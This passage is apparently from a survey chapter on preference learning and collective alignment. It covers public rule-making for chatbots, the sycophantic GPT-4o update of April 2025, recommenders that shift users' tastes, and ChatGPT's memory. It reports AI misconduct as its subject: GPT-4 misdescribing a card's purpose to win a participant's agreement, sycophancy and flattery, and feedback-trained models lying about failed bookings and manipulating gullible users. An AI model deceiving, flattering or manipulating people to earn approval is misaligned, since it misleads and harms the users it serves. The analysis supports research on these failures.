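People did not always describe their preferences correctly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. On this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information about the user, although the difference may be noise. People may make similar mistakes when they describe their moral values. The moral graph trial did not test whether a person's card predicted their choices, so it could not detect such mistakes.

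In GATE, GPT-4 chooses the questions, and the researchers simply told it to ask something informative. Li and colleagues suggest combining free-form questions with explicit calculations of uncertainty, like those that variational preference learning uses to select comparisons.

Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many comparisons to choose from, and that picking useful ones requires some idea of what people might value. Better calculations would not solve this problem. An interviewer who wants to know whether someone values integrity has to think to ask about a promise that is hard to keep. A system that considers only whether users want detail or brevity will calculate no benefit from asking about their faith.

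### Rules from the public: Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have used public input to write rules for a model that serves everybody. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. A language model uses these principles to compare possible responses, and its judgments replace some of the human judgments in RLHF. For *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot.

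In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They could add their own statements after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that a constitution could not meet, which left 275 statements.

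Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

A statement with 95% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.76, while one with 100% and 50% scores only 0.5. A small group therefore has as much influence as a large one and can block a statement that the majority likes.

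The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 only to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 separate ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. A statement's score also depends on the number of groups. With 90% support in every group, a statement scores 0.81 if there are two groups but 0.66 if there are four, which would exclude it.

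Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public-constitution model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. However, they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

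Broad agreement can also come from vagueness. Klingefjord and colleagues found that what this process put forward as shared values included statements that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. Nearly everyone can support the second, even people who disagree about what is right.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), by contrast, people ranked responses and researchers worked out the rules. The company wanted to check its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their choices, and scored and wrote criteria for judging the responses.

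OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure does not show that people agree with the text of the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. For example, the rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum is compatible with several rankings.

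OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automatic method missed, for example, that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read the responses of a much larger group.

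| | Huang and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 Americans who had heard of generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
| Their task | Write rules and vote on them | Rank responses and explain why |
| How answers became rules | Agreement across two opinion groups | Proposals from a model or a researcher |
| What changed | The constitution of an experimental model | Parts of the Model Spec |

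Both companies kept much of the control. Anthropic's researchers and their partners chose the first 21 statements, moderated the rest and set the cut-off. OpenAI adopted some changes after an internal review, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Some control is reasonable, because people ranking responses to a single prompt may not consider that a permissive rule could allow large-scale political manipulation. But that control made the public's role advisory. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that alignment is mainly a question of governance, and that the people a system affects need ways to contest decisions about it, but neither exercise gave participants a way to appeal.

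OpenAI has continued this work, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in. In *CoVal* (January 2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with rubrics, which turn participants' own values into explicit criteria for judging a response. Scores based on these rubrics predicted human rankings that the researchers had held back. The values cards lacked this kind of check. The result shows that stated values can help predict choices, though scoring a response still requires deciding how much each criterion counts.

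### How far the interviewer shapes the answers

Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 changed people's judgments. Participants interviewed by GPT-4 answered the test questions in about the same proportions as those who wrote a paragraph instead. This is only mildly reassuring, because a five-minute conversation about email addresses is unlikely to change anyone's values. Each version of each task also had only 20 to 30 participants, and the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

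The moral graph interviews are more concerning. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a Christian participant first says that abortion is murder and that the girl should not have one. GPT-4 asks about the participant's own experience and drafts a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepts the card only for Christians, because helping people follow other religions would violate her faith.

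GPT-4 assures her that the card reflects her personal values and would not guide conversations with all users. She rejects it again. GPT-4 then says that the process concerns how ChatGPT interacts with her specifically. She answers, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanks her for submitting the value. But the process was meant to build a shared graph for training models that other people would use. GPT-4 had gained her agreement by misdescribing the card's purpose, and the drafted card left out her condition.

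The researchers present this interview as a success because it turned an ideological statement into a more personal value. But her first answer was a rule, and she may have meant it as one. The format requires values to be written as things to pay attention to, so it cannot express the view that certain acts are always wrong. The satisfaction survey could not reveal this problem if people had come to accept the interviewer's version of their views. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so satisfying those preferences does not show that a system has respected their agency.

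GPT-4 also wrote the stories that people used to compare values, each meant to make a change in values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the graph and that they do not know how easily a convincing story sways people. Researchers could test this by writing two equally persuasive stories, one for each direction between the same two values, and showing them to different groups. If most people in both groups said the character had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

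The interviews need a similar test, in which different models interview the same people a week apart. Some cards would change even if the model stayed the same, as the kidney participants' answers did, so the same model would have to interview a second group twice. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the difference came from the interviewer.

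## ChatGPT: learning from users' ratings and remembered details

PRISM and Community Alignment had to recruit people to compare replies. A chatbot in public use can learn from its own users for free, because they rate replies, keep talking or leave, and mention facts about themselves. But the chatbot also influences its users while it learns from them, and it may learn to please them in ways that don't benefit them.

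### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

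OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

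An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to leave her job to sell candles and asks ChatGPT for its opinion. The table lists the scores of two replies on the primary signal and on user ratings, and their totals under two different weights on ratings.

| Reply | Primary signal | User ratings | Total, weight 0.2 on ratings | Total, weight 0.4 on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
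| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one when the weight on ratings passes 0.375. Suppose two teams each propose moving 0.2 of the weight from the primary signal to something that rewards agreement. The candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both, so developers who tested the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

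OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The update did well on the standard test sets, but none of the test sets that the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

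The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other data, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would pass such a test easily.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and gave more weight to hands-on testing. As with the limit on harm in Safe RLHF, users' approval can't offset failing a test that blocks the release.

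### Preferences that a system can change

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to the company's focus on short-term feedback and says the company will weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But over time, a system can change what satisfies people. Participants in the kidney study changed their answers without any system trying to influence them, but a chatbot or recommender may be rewarded for causing such changes.

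*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the reward for an action also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes any belief, emotion or preference that affects their judgment. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the developer has to decide which state of mind to use when judging each action.

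Suppose a recommender shows a woman one item a day for four days. She likes news at first. After she sees one heated debate or one piece of outrage, she likes outrage from the next day on, and nothing changes her back. Her ratings, also invented, are as follows:

| Item | Rating while she likes news | Rating once she likes outrage |
|---|---|---|
| News | 5 | 1 |
| Heated debate | 3 | 4 |
| Outrage | −5 | 8 |

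The next table shows the four-day totals for three plans. "Earlier" applies her tastes from the first day to every item, "later" applies the tastes she ends up with, and "current" applies her tastes on the day she sees each item.

| Plan | Earlier preferences | Current preferences | Later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| News every day | **20** | 20 | 20 |
| One debate, then outrage | −12 | **27** | 28 |
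| Outrage every day | −20 | 19 | **32** |

A different sequence of items is optimal under each standard. The recommender should show her only news if it is judged by her earlier preferences. It should show outrage from the start if it is judged by her later ones, since she will approve in the end. If it is judged by her current preferences, it should begin with a debate, which she minds much less than outrage and which makes her enjoy the outrage that follows.

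Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems implicitly apply one or another of these standards. Recommenders that maximise clicks use something close to current preferences, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. RLHF for language models is closer to using later preferences, because people judge a response after reading it. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it over a long interaction is closest to using earlier preferences.

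Using earlier preferences can trap people, though it may seem the safest choice. If the woman had liked outrage when the recommender first learned her tastes, it would keep showing her outrage even if she later came to prefer news. Relying on earlier preferences can also make people unhappy in ways they didn't foresee. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

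Planning further ahead does not reliably help either. Under current preferences, a recommender that considered only one day would show the woman news, which she rates 5, instead of a debate, which she rates 3. One that planned for two days would show a debate and then outrage, for a total of 11 instead of 10. Planning further ahead can help with clickbait. A short-sighted system shows it to get the immediate click, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because users lose trust. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could therefore reduce some kinds of harmful influence and encourage others.

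The ratings alone can't show which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that could turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. He objects beforehand, but would want more conspiracy theories afterwards. They also describe an AI trainer that could nudge a tired woman to exercise. She objects beforehand too, but wants the nudges once she has more energy. Many people would condemn the first influence and welcome the second, but a formula that uses only the ratings has to treat them alike because the numbers are the same.

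Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their own proposal allows a policy only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. If the woman would read the news without a recommender, this rule permits only news. It also forbids the trainer's nudges. The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the developer knows how people's preferences will change. Real developers would have to estimate this, which would make the choice even harder.

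### Training on users' reactions

Some months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found more serious problems in simulations. The researchers trained a small language model on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. The trained model encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave better ratings when it lied.

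In one setting, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and behaved properly with everyone else. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss such harm. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulation probably made targeting easier than it would be with real users, since the researchers had written clues about gullibility into the simulated users' backgrounds.

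*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with users of Meta's chatbot, who could give a reply a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and gave it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights on helpfulness and safety. Each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
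|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart (a "Love" reaction) to the last message of a friendly conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version that gave these reactions the most weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

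Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The change in tone affected everyone who used that version, including the great majority who never reacted. The reward model predicted Love reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of these reactions. But a heart is a narrow measure of what people want from a reply. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love only when a reply is already very helpful, which would again replace a weight with a limit.

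*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later report on a chatbot in public use, reaches the stricter conclusion that models that predict thumbs-up ratings, or whether users will continue a conversation, are unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. The chatbot's developers found that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often skip it when the model asks a useful clarifying question. They now use these predictive models only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies.

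*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, takes the opposite view. It argues that user feedback reflects real preferences, so training on it directly avoids the mistakes of a reward model. In live tests, watch time rose by 0.61% with direct feedback and 0.54% with a reward model. Direct feedback may well remove one source of error, but watch time can't show whether viewers were glad they had watched or whether their tastes had changed.

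How strongly ratings favour agreeable replies varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* measures how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' replies, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. This may be because Chatbot Arena's voters choose the reply they personally like, whereas Community Alignment's annotators were judging replies for a study of values. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings are more like Chatbot Arena's votes in this respect.

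### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT also learns about users without asking for ratings. Its memory feature saves short notes about a person, such as "User prefers concise answers", and can add them to later conversations. In October 2026, press reports described these notes as detailed psychological profiles. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the main figures: the chatbot created 96% of memories without the user asking, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights.

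The figures come from Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them. The histories of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 memories. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so the sample excludes occasional users.

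Each percentage depends on how the researchers measured it:

- **96% unprompted:** They searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" and "save". A request in other words would count as ChatGPT's own decision. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save useful details without a request.
- **28% personal data:** GPT-4o applied the legal definitions, which cover ordinary details such as names. Its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time in a sample of 100, so this figure is rough. About 7% of memories contained data in the law's more protected categories, most often health.
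- **52% psychological:** This covers emotions and beliefs, but 73% of these memories recorded desires, which include everyday preferences and goals. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human ones 93% of the time.

A larger analysis supports the first figure. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 memories from 766 users and found that 99.4% showed no sign that the user had requested them. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But some recorded drug names and doses, and more than a quarter of users had memories that identified other people, such as children or colleagues, without their consent. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the memories and describes the work as a first pass that may contain errors.

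A memory can also be wrong about what someone wants. One participant in the study by Dash and colleagues asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. This is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been choosing music for a friend. GPT-4o classified 77% of memories as stating or paraphrasing what the user had written, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to.

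### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* has since tested this directly, using 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing when it should correct or challenge the user. Each message came from an invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

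All 14 models became more agreeable when given the user's profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text did not cause the increase. The user's profile also had less effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the message. The results show how sensitive the models are to a profile, but they don't measure how often real users receive such replies, because the people were invented and the messages were meant to provoke agreement.

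How a system stores memories also seems to matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in memory systems than in models that read the earlier chats. Extracting memories from conversations caused much of the increase. One remedy the paper proposes is to include the assistant's own messages, which might help because notes about a user's beliefs can leave out the assistant's reasons for disagreeing.

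*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in several models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was poor at building profiles. Information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. Memory can also create a new kind of false agreement, in which a model confirms that it remembers something the user never told it. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this by asking models about plausible but false memories.

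### The case for personalisation, and users' control

In 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and no single default could suit them all. Its response to the GPT-4o episode included more personalisation, with a choice of default personalities. Besides the gains Zervas predicted from knowing users' preferences, memory saves people from explaining their job, diet or preferred format in every conversation.

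A model can provide many of these benefits without agreeing with anyone. Remembering that someone wants short answers gives it no reason to endorse a false claim. Remembering the user's politics might, but the model could use that information to explain opposing arguments in familiar terms. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by Meta researchers, suggests leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction or disagreement. This seems better than removing memory altogether, although the system would have to recognise such tasks.

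The privacy objection is harder to answer because useful notes are often personal. Werdmuller argues that AI companies may not act in users' interests and should not hold such information. ChatGPT users can read and delete their memories in the settings, but only if they know the list exists. Garimella also points out that deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the memories saved from it.

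Dash and colleagues built a tool that intervenes earlier, warning users what a message could reveal and suggesting a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, the researchers judged around nine in ten of the new versions to be as useful as the originals. But a general question gives the system less to learn from, so users who rely on such a tool give up some personalisation.

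IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that every major provider now also uses consumer chats to train later models by default. Users can opt out, but Google's chatbot then generally stops saving their conversations, so they can't easily return to an unfinished one. Someone who accepts training to avoid this inconvenience may not have meaningfully agreed to it.

Even with better settings for controlling stored preferences, a user could also confirm that a preference is accurate without noticing that the system had changed what she prefers. If the woman in the recommender example checked her profile on the fourth day, she would find a note that she likes outrage, and she would confirm it. A dated history of her preferences, with the items she had seen before each change, would at least let her ask whether the recommender had caused the change.
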